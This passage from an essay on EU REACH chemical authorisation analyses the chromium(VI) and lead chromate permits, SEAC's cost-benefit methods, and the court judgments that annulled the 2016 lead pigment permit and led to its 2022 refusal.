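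SEAC thought Tata had, if anything, understated its lost profits, because the company assumed it would win back every customer once it had a working substitute. The committees found more fault with Tata's health assessment. Tata had left out the cost of treating cancer, used outdated survival statistics, and failed to allow for the delay before cancers appear in workers who have since left. For maintenance work it had modelled exposure rather than measured it, and it had based its estimate of emissions to air on three measurements. SEAC called the flaws in the valuation minor. That seems right, because no plausible correction would multiply the health cost by the 2,500 needed to close the gap.

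The European Commission reached a similar result for Tata's Dutch plant at IJmuiden. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 9.6.2022* (2022) valued the cancer risk in the tens of thousands of euros and the benefits at more than a hundred million euros.

ArcelorMittal's application for two plants, in France and Spain, shows the calculation in more detail. The plants coat steel for food cans with chromium, and between 100 and 500 workers are directly exposed. ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Use of Chromium (VI) Trioxide* (2023) estimates 0.144 extra cancers by the end of 2028, valued at €393,709. That value is more precise than a straight-line assumption and an online survey can support. SEAC put the cost of a refusal at €40.5 million to €100 million, including lost profits for the company and its suppliers, higher costs for can makers, job losses, and damage from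 higher carbon dioxide emissions.

The exposure estimates depended on several choices by ArcelorMittal. For maintenance, the 90th percentile of nine measurements was 7.8 micrograms per cubic metre, but the company left out one very high reading, which reduced the figure to 1.7. For taking samples from the plating tanks, it used a computer model's result, about a tenth of the measured value, arguing that workers had been doing other jobs during the measurements. Its estimates for several tasks also assumed that workers wore masks that filter out most of the chromium.

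Each of these choices may be defensible, but both choices of data lowered the estimated risk. Even if the true health cost were ten times the estimate, it would be about €3.9 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the cost of a refusal.

### Pollutants that do not go away

The method does not work for substances that persist and accumulate. With chromium(VI), RAC can estimate how many cancers a given exposure will cause. But a persistent pollutant may do harm in other countries, or decades after the factory closes, perhaps in ways that nobody has studied. No one can estimate how many cases a kilogram will cause, so there is no number to multiply by a monetary value.

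SEAC therefore looks at cost-effectiveness, meaning the cost of preventing each kilogram of emissions. If refusing a permit would cost society €2 million and prevent the release of 100 kilograms, the cost is €20,000 per kilogram. ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* (2019) describes this approach as having an advantage, since nobody has to put a price on the benefits. However, it provides no break-even point. A cost of €20,000 per kilogram may look reasonable if other measures against similar chemicals cost as much, but that comparison cannot show whether any of them were worth it.

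EAERE, an association of environmental economists that has taken part in SEAC's debate on this, names three unsolved problems: how to discount future harm, how far ahead to look, and how to allow for some persistent substances being more damaging than others (EAERE, 2025). The choice of discount rate alone can decide the outcome. Harm worth €1 million in a century's time counts as about €52,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, but about €370,000 at 1%.

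### Is the comparison fair?

Critics object that applicants give concrete figures for the benefits, while many of the harms are uncertain or have no figure at all. ChemSec cites ECHA's review of the first 100 opinions, which found that applicants had overstated the benefits in 75% of cases while understating the harm to workers and the public. ClientEarth argues that a narrow focus on figures favours companies that continue using dangerous substances over those that replace them. ClientEarth (2021) separately proposes that the committees give a negative opinion when evidence is weak or missing, instead of recommending stricter conditions or a shorter permit.

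ECHA describes socio-economic analysis as a way to support decisions, not replace them, and the ArcelorMittal opinion leaves the overall balancing of interests to the Commission. The analysis can also understate the case for authorisation. In both steel cases, SEAC listed costs of refusal that it had not valued, such as disruption to customers and indirect job losses. RAC's straight-line estimate also probably overstates the number of cancers.

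Economists would add that any decision puts an implicit price on health. Refusing ArcelorMittal's permit would have cost at least €40.5 million to prevent 0.144 cancers, or about €280 million per cancer. The same money could prevent far more illness elsewhere. This is a good argument against refusing the permit on health grounds alone, though nobody would have been obliged to spend the savings on health.

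These replies are most convincing for single factories, where the benefits are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the estimated harm, and weaker when a permit covers many workplaces. For decorative chrome plating, which puts a shiny finish on products such as lipstick cases, RAC and SEAC estimated around 11 fatal cancers a year, according to ChemSec. At SEAC's values, that harm amounts to €58 million to €79 million a year, which is large enough that an error in the claimed benefits could change the result. Missing exposure data also matters more for these broad permits, and was one reason a court struck down an industry-wide chromium permit in 2023.

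The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025* (2025) gave several suppliers a 12-year permit to provide chromium compounds for sealing aircraft parts, despite doubts about exposure. RAC had concluded that worker protection was not appropriate or effective, and doubted that the suppliers' data represented all their customers. The Commission noted that the estimated cancer risk was higher than in comparable applications, but it called the estimates conservative, found that the benefits outweighed the risk, and added safety conditions. Under ClientEarth's proposal, evidence this weak could have led to a negative opinion.

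Even with better data, the question of who bears the risk would remain. ChemSec argues that the buyer of a lipstick benefits while someone else gets cancer. Adding up benefits and harms in euros hides this, because a permit can pass if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners never compensate the losers. The objection is strongest for people who live near a plant and gain little from it. Workers' interests are more mixed, since they might lose their jobs if a permit is refused. In the IJmuiden decision, the Commission wrote that it had taken "any relevant distributional impact" into account, but it did not describe one.

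A typical factory passes this comparison easily. In the invented example, losses of less than €1 million were enough to justify exposing 100 people to a carcinogen for 12 years, and closing almost any production line of that size would cost more. A single company applying for its own site usually finds it harder to meet the other condition in Article 60(4), that no suitable alternative exists.

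## The lead chromates permit and why the courts annulled it

The lead pigment permit failed on that condition. SEAC had accepted that the benefits of the pigments outweighed the risks and that no substitute was suitable. The Commission was less sure about the substitutes, but it granted the permit and asked for more evidence afterwards. Sweden challenged the permit in court, and the judges had to decide how sure the Commission should have been that no substitute was suitable before granting it.

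### One application for many products

DCC Maastricht applied as an "only representative", an EU-based company that takes on the REACH duties of a manufacturer outside the EU. ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) describes the business behind the application as Canadian.

The application covered the same six uses for both pigments. Three were in paint, two in plastics, and one in road markings that workers melt onto the surface. None was for consumers, but the range of products was still very wide. DCC Maastricht's examples, which it did not claim were complete, included car boot covers, warning signs, containers for pharmaceutical waste, pipes for the petrochemical industry, cranes, farm machinery and steel bridges. The pigment requirements differ between these products, so a pigment that fades after a few years in the sun might be useless on a motorway sign but adequate for a waste container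 kept indoors.

ECHA invited comments on alternatives and received them from manufacturers in the EU, companies that used the pigments, trade associations, member states and campaign groups. One participant submitted evidence, which the Court of Justice of the European Union later mentioned, that substitutes for all six uses were on the EU market, at least under certain conditions.

RAC and SEAC adopted their opinions on 11 December 2014. RAC could not set a safe level for either hazard, so DCC Maastricht could obtain a permit only through the socio-economic route. RAC considered the safety measures adequate, provided that workers wore the protective equipment described in the application, above all the masks. SEAC agreed with DCC Maastricht that no alternative was technically and economically feasible for its customers.

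SEAC was therefore judging what these particular customers could do. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) acknowledges that, before the 2019 judgment, nobody separately considered whether a suitable alternative was available in general. In principle, SEAC could accept that other companies had switched to lead-free pigments and still conclude that DCC Maastricht's customers had no suitable alternative.

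### A permit with the doubts written in

The Commission received the opinions on 2 January 2015 and took 20 months to decide, while discussing the application with national governments in the REACH Committee. Two member states and Norway said that nobody on their territory used lead chromates in yellow road paint, and one of the two had banned this use 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the permit, three voted against, and two abstained. Sweden voted against, and so did Denmark, according to MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 25. februar 2021* (2021), a Danish case report.

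The European Commission, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016* (2016), repeated SEAC's finding that there were no suitable alternatives and concluded that it should therefore authorise all six uses. But it then referred three times to "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives" for everything the uses covered. Because of these difficulties, it made the review periods shorter than SEAC had recommended:

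| Use | SEAC's recommendation | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing pigment into paint | 12 years | 7 years |
| Painting metal in factories | 12 years | 7 years |
| Mixing pigment into premixes for plastics | 12 years | 7 years |
| Colouring plastics in factories | 12 years | 7 years |
| Painting metal or road markings outside factories | 7 years | 4 years |
| Applying hot-melt road markings | 7 years | 4 years |

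SEAC had recommended long periods because it saw no suitable substitutes and thought the health risk very low, and because innovation in pigments is slow and some products need reliable colours for safety. It recommended shorter periods for the last two uses, partly because it already had doubts about road markings. The periods ran from the sunset date, so these two uses had less than three years left when the Commission granted the permit.

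The Commission also let customers use the pigment only if their product needed performance that no other substance could achieve. It listed the properties that might make the pigment necessary, such as colour, opacity, durability, heat resistance and not leaching out of the product. In practice, each customer had to judge for itself whether it met this condition, at least at first.

Customers then had to send ECHA a detailed justification of their need for the pigments by 30 June 2017, almost ten months after the Commission had granted the permit. DCC Maastricht had to report on this information to the Commission by the end of 2017. For the four uses with seven-year permits, it also had to describe more precisely in the report what the permit covered.

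For road markings, the Commission excluded from the permit any country that already banned lead chromates in them. It had checked with the member states and found that some had replaced or banned the pigments on their roads. This was good evidence that lead-free markings work, since road markings serve the same purpose in every country. Differences in climate or traffic might explain why one country could switch and another could not, but the Commission did not mention any.

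On a sympathetic reading, the Commission authorised all six uses because it could not tell which customers needed the pigments. The application covered thousands of tonnes of pigment for a very wide range of products, some of which probably did need it, and refusing everything would have hurt the customers who made them. The Commission therefore told customers to use the pigments only where necessary and planned to find out later where that was. This was lawful only if REACH allowed the Commission to grant a permit before finding that out.

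### Sweden's challenge

In October 2016, four campaign groups (ClientEarth, ChemSec, the EEB and IPEN) asked the Commission to reconsider the permit, but it refused. Sweden sued on 28 November 2016. According to EVISA (2019), Sweden argued that the Commission knew several member states had almost entirely stopped using lead chromates, and that plenty of alternatives existed.

According to a Danish government note published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, Sweden argued that the Commission had information showing viable alternatives for every use in the application. Sweden also argued that the Commission had not explained how it concluded that the conditions of Article 60(4) were met, and that a permit granted in breach of those conditions was contrary to Article 55's aim of replacing hazardous substances.

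### Who has to prove that there is no alternative

The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the permit on 7 March 2019. According to *A fresh coat of paint on the analysis of alternatives* (2019), by ClientEarth and ChemSec, this was the first time the court had examined whether a REACH permit was legal.

The judges first considered who bears the burden of proof, which the wording of Article 60(4) leaves somewhat unclear. The Commission may grant a permit only "if it is shown" that the benefits outweigh the risk "and if there are no suitable alternative substances". Read strictly, "it is shown" applies only to the benefits. But Recital 69 uses similar words for both conditions. Reading the two texts together, the General Court concluded that the applicant must also show that there is no suitable alternative. The Commission did not dispute this on appeal.

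As ClientEarth explains, the applicant therefore bears the risk that nobody can tell whether a suitable alternative exists. If the Commission still doesn't know after examining the evidence, it must refuse authorisation. Neither the Commission nor ECHA nor the maker of a rival product has to prove that a substitute would work.

The General Court held that, even under this rule, the Commission must itself verify that both conditions are met rather than wait for the applicant to persuade it. It must use evidence from the applicant, from others and from its own enquiries. It may rely on SEAC's opinion only if the reasoning is "full, consistent and relevant". If it isn't, the Commission must put questions to the committee. SEAC may not just list what the applicant and its critics have said. When the two sides contradict each other, someone must investigate further and reach a conclusion.

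### Which doubts are negligible

The General Court accepted that the Commission can grant a permit if the remaining uncertainties are negligible, but only after a detailed examination based on enough substantial and reliable information. The Commission cannot rely on mere hypotheses, or on assumptions that nobody has confirmed or that the available evidence contradicts.

The judges found that the Commission's doubts about the lead pigments were not negligible. The Commission had written that it could not fully establish the lack of alternatives. A participant in the consultation had provided evidence of substitutes for every use, and the Commission had not explained why the alternatives Sweden pointed to would not work.

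The breadth of the application made this worse. The General Court warned that if an applicant defines its uses broadly, doubts about one specific use can undermine the case for the other uses the application covers. For instance, if lead-free paint works on cranes, the case for a permit to paint metal in general is weaker, even if bridges still need lead paint.

The judges also explained that an applicant has to examine alternatives at the stage of the supply chain where the pigment serves its purpose, such as marking a road or making a crane visible. It doesn't yet do this when a factory mixes the powder into paint. This matters for an application like DCC Maastricht's, in which two of the six uses were only mixing. A company cannot justify mixing by how well the powder blends if the finished product would work just as well with another pigment. According to ClientEarth, an alternative can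 even be a change to the product that makes the substance's function unnecessary.

Sérafin, in the French case note *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l’octroi d’une autorisation*, calls this a strict interpretation of the socio-economic route. But the judgment is fairly lenient in one respect, because it also introduced the option of a substitution plan for applicants that cannot yet adopt an available substitute. A company behind its competitors therefore doesn't have to deny that their products work.

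### Can anyone prove that nothing else will work?

The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 20 May 2019. ECHA supported the Commission, while Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament supported Sweden. None of the 23 governments that had voted for the permit intervened to defend it. On 25 February 2021, the judges rejected all three of the Commission's arguments against the annulment.

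The Commission now agreed that the applicant has to prove its case, but it argued that the General Court had set a standard no applicant could meet. The General Court had written that an applicant fails if "there remain uncertainties" about the lack of alternatives. The Commission said that any scientific assessment is uncertain, because new information may later prove it wrong. Taken literally, the General Court's wording would make every permit on the socio-economic route illegal.

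The Court of Justice replied that this sentence has to be read in context. It is about who loses if the applicant's evidence falls short and doesn't set how much evidence is enough. Elsewhere in its judgment, the General Court had expressly allowed negligible uncertainties. Neither the applicant nor the Commission needs absolute certainty.

The Commission was right that some scientific uncertainty always remains. A paint company might test every yellow pigment on the market and find that each one fades too quickly, but it could not rule out that someone will invent a better one next year. It would be unreasonable to refuse a permit because of that possibility when nothing in the application points to a better pigment. But suppose a rival tells ECHA that it has sold lead-free paint for the same kind of crane for ten years, and the applicant doesn't respond. This doubt is about a particular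 product, and the applicant could address it by testing the paint or explaining why its own customers' cranes are different.

The doubts about the lead pigments were of this more specific kind. Whole countries had already stopped using them in road markings, and the Commission could have investigated this before granting the permit. So the objection is a good argument against requiring certainty, but it does little to justify this decision.

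It does point to a real problem, though, since neither court defined "negligible". Even ClientEarth has interpreted the rule in different ways. Its *The European Court annulled an authorisation* said that an applicant fails if it cannot show "with certainty" that there are no alternatives, which is the reading that the Commission feared and the Court of Justice later rejected. The checklist that ClientEarth and ChemSec wrote for SEAC in 2019 was more lenient. It allowed SEAC to accept an application despite serious doubts, unless the applicant had caused them by providing inadequate information. ClientEarth's *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) again takes a stricter line, saying that the Commission must refuse if the uncertainties are more than negligible. A committee could reach opposite conclusions about the same application depending on which of these texts it followed.

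A single factory can also satisfy the rule much more easily than a supplier with hundreds of customers, because the factory can test substitutes on its own products, while some doubts will almost certainly remain in the supplier's case. The 2019 checklist suggests granting a permit only for uses that the applicant has defined precisely and supported with evidence. That would protect customers with a strong case but leave out small companies that may need the substance just as much and cannot prove it.

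ClientEarth opposes giving permits shorter review periods when the evidence is weak, and wants ECHA to rewrite a 2013 paper that allows this. Its position follows from the judgments when the doubt is about whether a substitute already exists, because if one does, a four-year permit is as unlawful as a twelve-year one. But the Commission may have established that there is no substitute today and still be unsure when one will become available. A short review period is then a sensible precaution, because the Commission can check again sooner.

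The two kinds of doubt are sometimes hard to separate. Limburgse Urethane Castings applied for a permit to use MOCA, a chemical for making polyurethane parts. SEAC noted uncertainty about whether and when the company would find a successful substitute. ClientEarth complains that SEAC did not say how serious this uncertainty was or how much it weakened the company's plan. The criticism is fair, but uncertainty about the outcome of future research is different from evidence that a competitor already sells a substitute.

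### Why conditions cannot replace a finding

The Commission also argued that it had not left the question of alternatives open. It said it had granted only a partial permit, for uses where nothing else would do, based on objective criteria such as heat resistance and opacity. It added that national inspectors could check whether customers met these criteria.

The Court of Justice disagreed because the supposed limit only repeated the law. Article 60(4) already forbids a permit where a suitable alternative exists. Nobody can tell from a permit to use a pigment "only where there is no alternative" which products it covers.

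A permit can be limited by performance. The Commission might, for example, allow the yellow pigment only in paint for outdoor signs that must keep their colour for ten years under a named test. Inspectors could check whether a sign had to meet that standard, and the Commission could establish beforehand that no other pigment met it. The 2016 permit listed the relevant properties but set no level for any of them. To enforce it, an inspector would have had to repeat the Commission's assessment by working out what performance a product needed and whether any other pigment could provide it.

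The deadline for customers' justifications had a similar flaw. The Court of Justice held that the Commission was asking whether alternatives existed after it had already authorised the uses. REACH requires the Commission to establish that no alternative is available before it grants a permit. ClientEarth notes that, under the General Court's judgment, the Commission cannot postpone the question until the review report either.

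Companies' incentive to provide information depends on whether the Commission asks for it before or after deciding on the permit. Before the decision, an applicant that fails to explain its customers' needs risks getting no permit. Afterwards, customers can already use the pigment, and a vague answer may have no consequences for them until somebody acts on it. The customers with the best access to substitutes also have the least reason to say so. The Commission can still ask permit holders for reports, for instance on workers' exposure or progress with research, but it cannot use them to fill a gap in the case for granting the permit.

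### Why a substitute may perform worse

The Commission's remaining argument was about how well an alternative has to perform. It admitted that alternatives were on the market for the intended uses, but said that they did not perform as well as the lead pigments. It claimed to have used its discretion to set the acceptable loss of performance at zero. It argued that the General Court had mistaken this policy choice for uncertainty, when the Commission had always been certain that no alternative met the threshold and so none would work.

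This does not fit the 2016 decision very well. If any loss of performance ruled out a substitute, and every substitute performed worse, the Commission would have had no "difficulties" to report. It also would not have needed to require that the pigment's performance be necessary for the intended use, a condition that makes sense only if lower performance is enough for some products. The Court of Justice also concluded from the decision itself that the Commission had remained uncertain.

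The judges added in paragraph 56 of the judgment that the permit would have been illegal even if the Commission's account were true. They reasoned that requiring a replacement to perform just as well, as a matter of principle, adds a condition that is not in REACH. It is also likely to prevent replacement, which is one of the main purposes of the law.

Companies chose lead chromates because they combine bright colour with opacity and durability, and then designed their paints around these pigments. A new pigment may be safer and more heat-resistant but slightly less bright, or as bright but less opaque. If it must match lead chromates on every property, one small disadvantage is enough to reject it. Under that test, a hazardous substance is harder to replace the more useful properties it has, even in products that need only one or two of them.

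A zero threshold would also make the test of alternatives almost meaningless. An applicant could define the required performance as whatever its own substance does, then show that nothing else matches it exactly. For many substances this would be easy, and the applicant wouldn't have to ask what customers need. A company that had spent years developing a safer pigment could lose to the hazardous one because the safer yellow was slightly duller. The Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the first judgment for a similar reason in *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), saying that companies should benefit from being ahead in replacing hazardous substances.

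In paragraph 56, the judges objected to rejecting every loss of performance in principle, but the Commission can still find a particular loss unacceptable for a particular use. For example, a less durable coating is not a suitable alternative if it would make an aircraft part fail. The judges did not specify there how much loss is tolerable, and the result did not depend on the paragraph because they had already rejected the Commission's argument on other grounds. Still, it would be hard for the Commission to defend a threshold of zero loss after the EU's highest court had called it contrary to the purpose of the law.

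When applicants say a product needs a certain level of performance, ClientEarth wants them to justify it with evidence that others can check, such as safety laws, certification rules, standard tests, or customer requirements. It would count customers' requirements only if the applicant documents them, shows that they represent most customers, and proves that those customers knew about the hazard and how well the alternative performs.

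ClientEarth argues that SEAC was still accepting much less than this in 2021. In Hapoc's application for chromium trioxide, SEAC acknowledged that its conclusion on alternatives ultimately depended on the final customers' aesthetic preferences. One committee member, Jean-Marc Brignon, dissented in writing because Hapoc had not convincingly shown that the detailed look of some metal-plated parts would affect demand for a whole car. In Doureca's application for the same substance, an alternative was rejected partly because it could produce only a matt finish, while customers wanted bright or satin.

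Some of this is unavoidable, because economic feasibility for the applicant counts too, and a company that cannot sell matt parts has an economic problem even if the parts work well. Applicants can therefore still argue for equal performance by predicting that customers will accept nothing less. A car maker that wants shiny trim has little reason to say it would accept anything else, and may never have been asked to choose between a slightly duller finish and a carcinogen in its supplier's factory. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of what customers would actually do, as ClientEarth proposes, although a small supplier may find it hard to get.

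### How closely judges look, and who can ask them to

The Commission also complained that the General Court had replaced the Commission's judgement with its own. It cited *ClientEarth v Commission*, which the same court decided four weeks later, on 4 April 2019. According to the Commission, the court held in that case that it should review the Commission's assessment of alternatives only for manifest (obvious) errors. The Commission argued that the court had found no such error in the lead pigment decision.

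The Court of Justice held that the General Court had not made its own assessment of the pigments. The General Court had read the Commission's assessment, seen that the Commission was still in doubt, and concluded that the law did not allow a permit while that doubt remained. That was a question of law, on which judges owe the Commission no deference, so the Court of Justice did not need to settle how much freedom the Commission has to weigh technical evidence.

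The difference could matter a great deal in other cases. If the Commission had examined each substitute and explained why it would fail on bridges, signs and cranes, Sweden would have had to show that this was obviously wrong, which is much harder. Leaving the doubts out of the decision would not have helped the Commission much, because it would still have had to explain why the evidence from the consultation was wrong, and the General Court criticised it for failing to explain why Sweden's alternatives could not be used.

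*ClientEarth v Commission* was about DEHP, a substance in some PVC that is toxic to reproduction. In 2016 the Commission allowed three recycling companies to use recycled PVC containing DEHP. The Commission refused ClientEarth's request to review the permit, and ClientEarth challenged the refusal in court. Marcus Navin-Jones, a lawyer in Brussels who advises companies, considered both this and the lead pigment judgment important for applicants, and noted that the Commission appeared not to have rejected an application until February 2019.

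ClientEarth took this indirect route because EU law gives governments easier access to the courts. A member state can challenge a Commission decision without showing that it is particularly affected. Private parties normally have to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which a campaign group acting for public health can rarely do. Such a group can instead ask the Commission to review the decision and then sue over the refusal. The groups that objected to the lead pigment permit did the same, and went to court in 2017.

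In the review procedure, the campaigners have to convince the Commission that its permit may be wrong, although the company originally had to prove that the permit was justified. The judges then examine the Commission's reply to the campaigners' objections, whereas Sweden could challenge the permit itself. Sweden had also sat in the committee where other governments described what was on their roads. A group outside that committee has to find such evidence elsewhere.

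ClientEarth lost in the General Court and appealed. On 25 February 2021, the day of the lead pigment judgment, Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's refusal to review the DEHP permit. According to Agence Europe's *Advocate General of Court proposes to annul Commission’s refusal to review authorisation*, she thought the Commission had assessed the permit's socio-economic benefits poorly. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, but hers shows that the assessment of a permit's benefits can also be open to legal challenge, even by a campaign group that first had to ask the Commission to review its decision.

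## What followed the annulment

The General Court annulled the lead pigment permit on 7 March 2019, but DCC Maastricht could lawfully sell the pigments in the EU for another three years, until the Commission refused its application in March 2022. For almost two of those years, the company did not have to comply with the permit's limits.

### How the annulment removed the limits

The General Court expected its judgment to stop sales. It accepted that this could seriously harm DCC Maastricht, but thought that protecting people's health justified it. The Commission had argued that an annulment would ban the pigments from the market, and the other parties agreed. Campaigners also read the judgment this way. The headline of EEB's *Court of Justice* (2019), a press release by one of the groups that had opposed the permit, ends with "stop selling dangerous paint immediately".

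They had all overlooked the rule that lets a company keep selling a substance while its application is pending. DCC Maastricht had already sold the pigments without a permit under this rule from May 2015 to September 2016. Annulling the permit restored the legal situation from before the Commission granted it, so the application was pending again. The company could sell both pigments for all six uses, with no cap on quantity and no review date.

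On appeal, the Commission admitted its mistake but still asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to overturn the annulment. If the Court refused, the Commission wanted it to keep the permit's effects in force, arguing that the permit protected people's health. Sweden, Denmark and Finland, which had gone to court to get rid of the permit, opposed this request.

In an order on interim measures of 21 November 2019, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice had already raised the possibility that sales could continue. That order does not appear to have restored the limits, because in February 2021 the judges still wrote that the annulment had left DCC Maastricht free to sell.

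### Why the judges kept an unlawful permit in force

The Court of Justice agreed with the Commission on this one point. When EU judges annul a decision, they may keep some of its effects in force, taking account of legal certainty and other public or private interests. The Court therefore compared what the company could do with the old permit and without it.

The permit limited DCC Maastricht to selling 3,000 tonnes of lead chromates a year for four uses, but without it the company could sell unlimited amounts for all six. The review period for the other two uses, painting outside factories and hot-melt road markings, would have ended on 21 May 2019, and the company had not asked for a renewal in time. The judges concluded that dropping the permit would increase the risk of serious and irreparable damage to health and the environment, so they kept it in force until the Commission made a new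 decision.

This was sensible given the choice the judges had, but it makes challenging a permit less attractive. A government or campaign group may win in court and still see sales continue under the annulled permit. If the judges don't keep the permit in force, the company may face fewer limits than before. Either way, sales stop only when the Commission refuses the application, and the judges set no deadline for that. The Commission took almost 13 months. When judges annulled a permit for chromium trioxide in 2023, they also kept it in force so that its safety measures would not lapse, but only for one year, according to the University of Copenhagen's case report *MRF 2023.94* (2023).

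### Is an alternative available to anyone?

While the appeal was pending, the European Commission changed how applicants and SEAC should assess alternatives. Its note of 27 May 2020 added a new first step, which is to ask whether a suitable alternative is available in general.

The alternative must be ready to use, as well as safer and feasible in the EU. A pigment still in development doesn't count, even at an advanced stage. Manufacturers must be able to produce enough of the alternative, and it must meet the legal requirements for sale. Companies must be able to use it by the sunset date or, if the applicant missed the application deadline, by the date of the Commission's decision.

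If such an alternative exists, the next question is whether the applicant and its downstream users can adopt it. Suppose a company applies to use a listed yellow pigment in paint for cranes, and the benefits outweigh the risk. There are three possible outcomes:

- Every safer pigment either fades too fast or is still in trials. No suitable alternative is available in general, so the Commission may grant a permit, and the company doesn't need a substitution plan.
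- Competitors already sell crane paint with a safer pigment, but the applicant's equipment cannot process it and a new production line would take three years. The Commission may grant a permit if the company submits a substitution plan.
- Competitors sell the safer paint and the applicant could make it too. The Commission must refuse.

Before the 2019 judgment, the first two companies would have been in the same position, because neither had an alternative that was feasible for it. Under the new test, the second company has to admit that its competitors have managed without the substance and commit to doing the same.

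The cut-off date can produce odd results, though. A safer pigment that will be ready a month after that date does not count as available in general, and the company needs no plan for switching to it. The Commission then has to rely on a short review period to make the company look again at alternatives.

The three outcomes also assume that someone can establish whether an alternative exists. In the note, the Commission did not explain how to tell a serious uncertainty from a negligible one, a distinction that eventually decided the lead pigment application.

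### What a substitution plan commits a company to

A crane paint company that lags behind its competitors might commit in its substitution plan to ordering new equipment in the first year, testing the paint in the second, and getting its customers' approval in the third. The company must justify the actions and their timing, explain what could delay them, and consider how it would respond. The plan can include research, such as how to make a competitor's pigment work in the company's own paint.

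The European Commission describes the plan as an obligation to carry out these actions. But the applicant writes the timetable, and a slower one can support a request for a longer permit. ClientEarth points out that in Hapoc's application, SEAC noted that the company might have overestimated how long some steps would take, but still found its plan credible. SEAC described the information as "of correct quality" without explaining what this meant.

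Some caution in a timetable is reasonable, since nobody can be sure how long tests will take and a company may later have to justify every delay. But the committees cannot use a plan to judge how long a permit should last if they don't know how much of its timetable is padding. SEAC could have asked Hapoc to state separately how long it expected each step to take and how much time it had added for delays.

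A similar problem arises at renewal. A 2021 proposal would have had RAC and SEAC deal with unreliable review reports by adding conditions, extra monitoring or a shorter review period. ClientEarth wanted them to give a negative opinion if the unreliability came from serious uncertainties, or if a company could not properly justify delays in its plan. ClientEarth's approach would make the plan harder to ignore while still protecting a company that was late for a good reason, such as a failed safety test.

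### The dispute over whether practice had changed enough

In October 2021, ClientEarth welcomed the new definition of an available alternative and the requirement for substitution plans. But it said the Commission and SEAC had postponed the other changes the 2019 judgment required because they hoped to win the appeal. According to ClientEarth, the Commission lost the appeal but still maintained that its practice complied with REACH.

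The Commission had some grounds for this. The Court of Justice had not defined which uncertainties are negligible, so both sides could claim to be following the judgment on this point.

The Commission's position is harder to defend on performance. When Limburgse Urethane Castings applied to use MOCA, SEAC wrote that customers would accept an alternative only if it reached the same level of performance "in all aspects". This is close to the requirement of zero loss of performance that the Court of Justice rejected, though here it came from customers. Customers can have good reasons for such a requirement, but SEAC needs evidence of them. When Blue Cube applied to renew a permit for trichloroethylene, SEAC asked for consumer surveys to confirm that lower performance would leave people worse off, but a company further down the supply chain could not provide any.

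ClientEarth also found gaps in the documents that guide the committees' work. The committees' decision tree had no branch for serious doubts about alternatives. A new template for opinions, published in September 2021, was better but did not define the different kinds of uncertainty. ClientEarth wanted the committees to distinguish between missing data, data that nobody can verify, and data that other evidence contradicts. An applicant can often supply missing data, whereas a contradiction requires SEAC to decide whom to believe.

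The Danish government also objected to the Commission's interpretation of the judgments. In July 2019, it wanted the Commission to rewrite a passage on the first judgment in a draft decision so that alternatives would be harder to reject (Pedersen, 2019, *Grundnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg*). In another government note, which Folketinget published later, Denmark asked the Commission to delete or substantially revise a passage on the 2021 judgment in a different draft. Denmark agreed that there were no alternatives for the uses in that second case. It was presumably concerned that the Commission would apply the same reading of the judgment to other permits, where it could change the result.

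### The same opinion and the opposite decision

On 17 March 2022, the European Commission refused the lead pigment application from DCC Maastricht, which had by then changed its name to DCL Corporation (NL). *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) covers the four remaining uses, all industrial.

The Commission considered the same SEAC opinion as in 2016, but this time it disagreed with the conclusion that there were no suitable alternatives, for two reasons. During ECHA's public consultation, other paint producers and their customers had described in detail how they used alternatives for the same purposes. Some member states had also phased out the pigments decades earlier, and companies there had switched successfully. The Commission concluded that SEAC had not addressed this evidence and that the company had not properly explained it.

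The Commission already had these doubts in 2016 but granted a permit anyway. In 2022, it decided that the company had failed to prove its case, so it did not have to reassess whether the benefits outweighed the risk.

The Commission wrote only that "it seems" there are alternatives on the market, and it rejected the application because "major uncertainties" remained. The courts intended the burden of proof to work this way, although it can be hard on an applicant whose product does need the substance. DCC Maastricht had also applied years before the Commission introduced the new test, but it had known about its competitors' evidence since the consultation, and the 2019 judgment had made clear how much depended on that evidence.

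### How much worse can a substitute be?

In the refusal, the Commission also abandoned the argument that a substitute must perform as well as the original. It now treats an alternative as technically feasible if it provides the function and level of performance that the use requires, even if the hazardous substance performs better.

When an alternative falls short of that level, the Commission considers whether the applicant or its customers could manage with reasonable extra effort. It will normally treat the alternative as infeasible only if the applicant has shown that they could not. Suppose crane paint needs to last 10 years, the lead paint lasts 15, and a lead-free paint lasts 12. The lead-free paint is feasible because 12 years is enough. If it lasted only 8 years, the applicant would have to show that it could not solve the problem with measures such as an extra coat or earlier repainting.

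"Reasonable" is as open to interpretation as "negligible", and the Commission says what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. An extra coat may be trivial for a crane but very expensive for a bridge that has to close for repainting. Still, under the new test, applicants must explain what would go wrong with a less durable paint.

### Two uses left out of the refusal

The Danish government supported the refusal but worried that it didn't cover two of the uses. According to the Danish Ministry of Environment's *Grundnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg* (2022), the Commission considered that the authorisation for those uses had expired in 2019 and that no new decision was needed. Denmark replied that the courts had annulled the permit containing that expiry date. Once the refusal replaced the old permit, someone might argue that the application for the two uses was still pending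 and that sales could resume. The same problem had arisen with the General Court's 2019 judgment.

Denmark wanted the Commission to either refuse all six uses explicitly or provide a convincing legal analysis. In its final decision, the Commission formally refused only four. It explained in the introductory reasons that the other two "are not allowed" because the company had submitted no review report for them. The Commission's intention is clear, but listing all six uses in the formal refusal would have removed the doubt.

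The Danish Ministry of Environment expected a qualified majority of governments to support the draft refusal, which covered up to 2,500 tonnes of pigment a year. It also expected the refusal to have no significant economic effects. Two Danish trade union organisations supported their government's position, even though refusals can lead to job losses. The ministry also noted that the 2016 permit had allowed some lead-containing products that Denmark had previously banned, so the refusal would restore some of the protection Danish law had provided.

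### Nearly seven years of lawful sales

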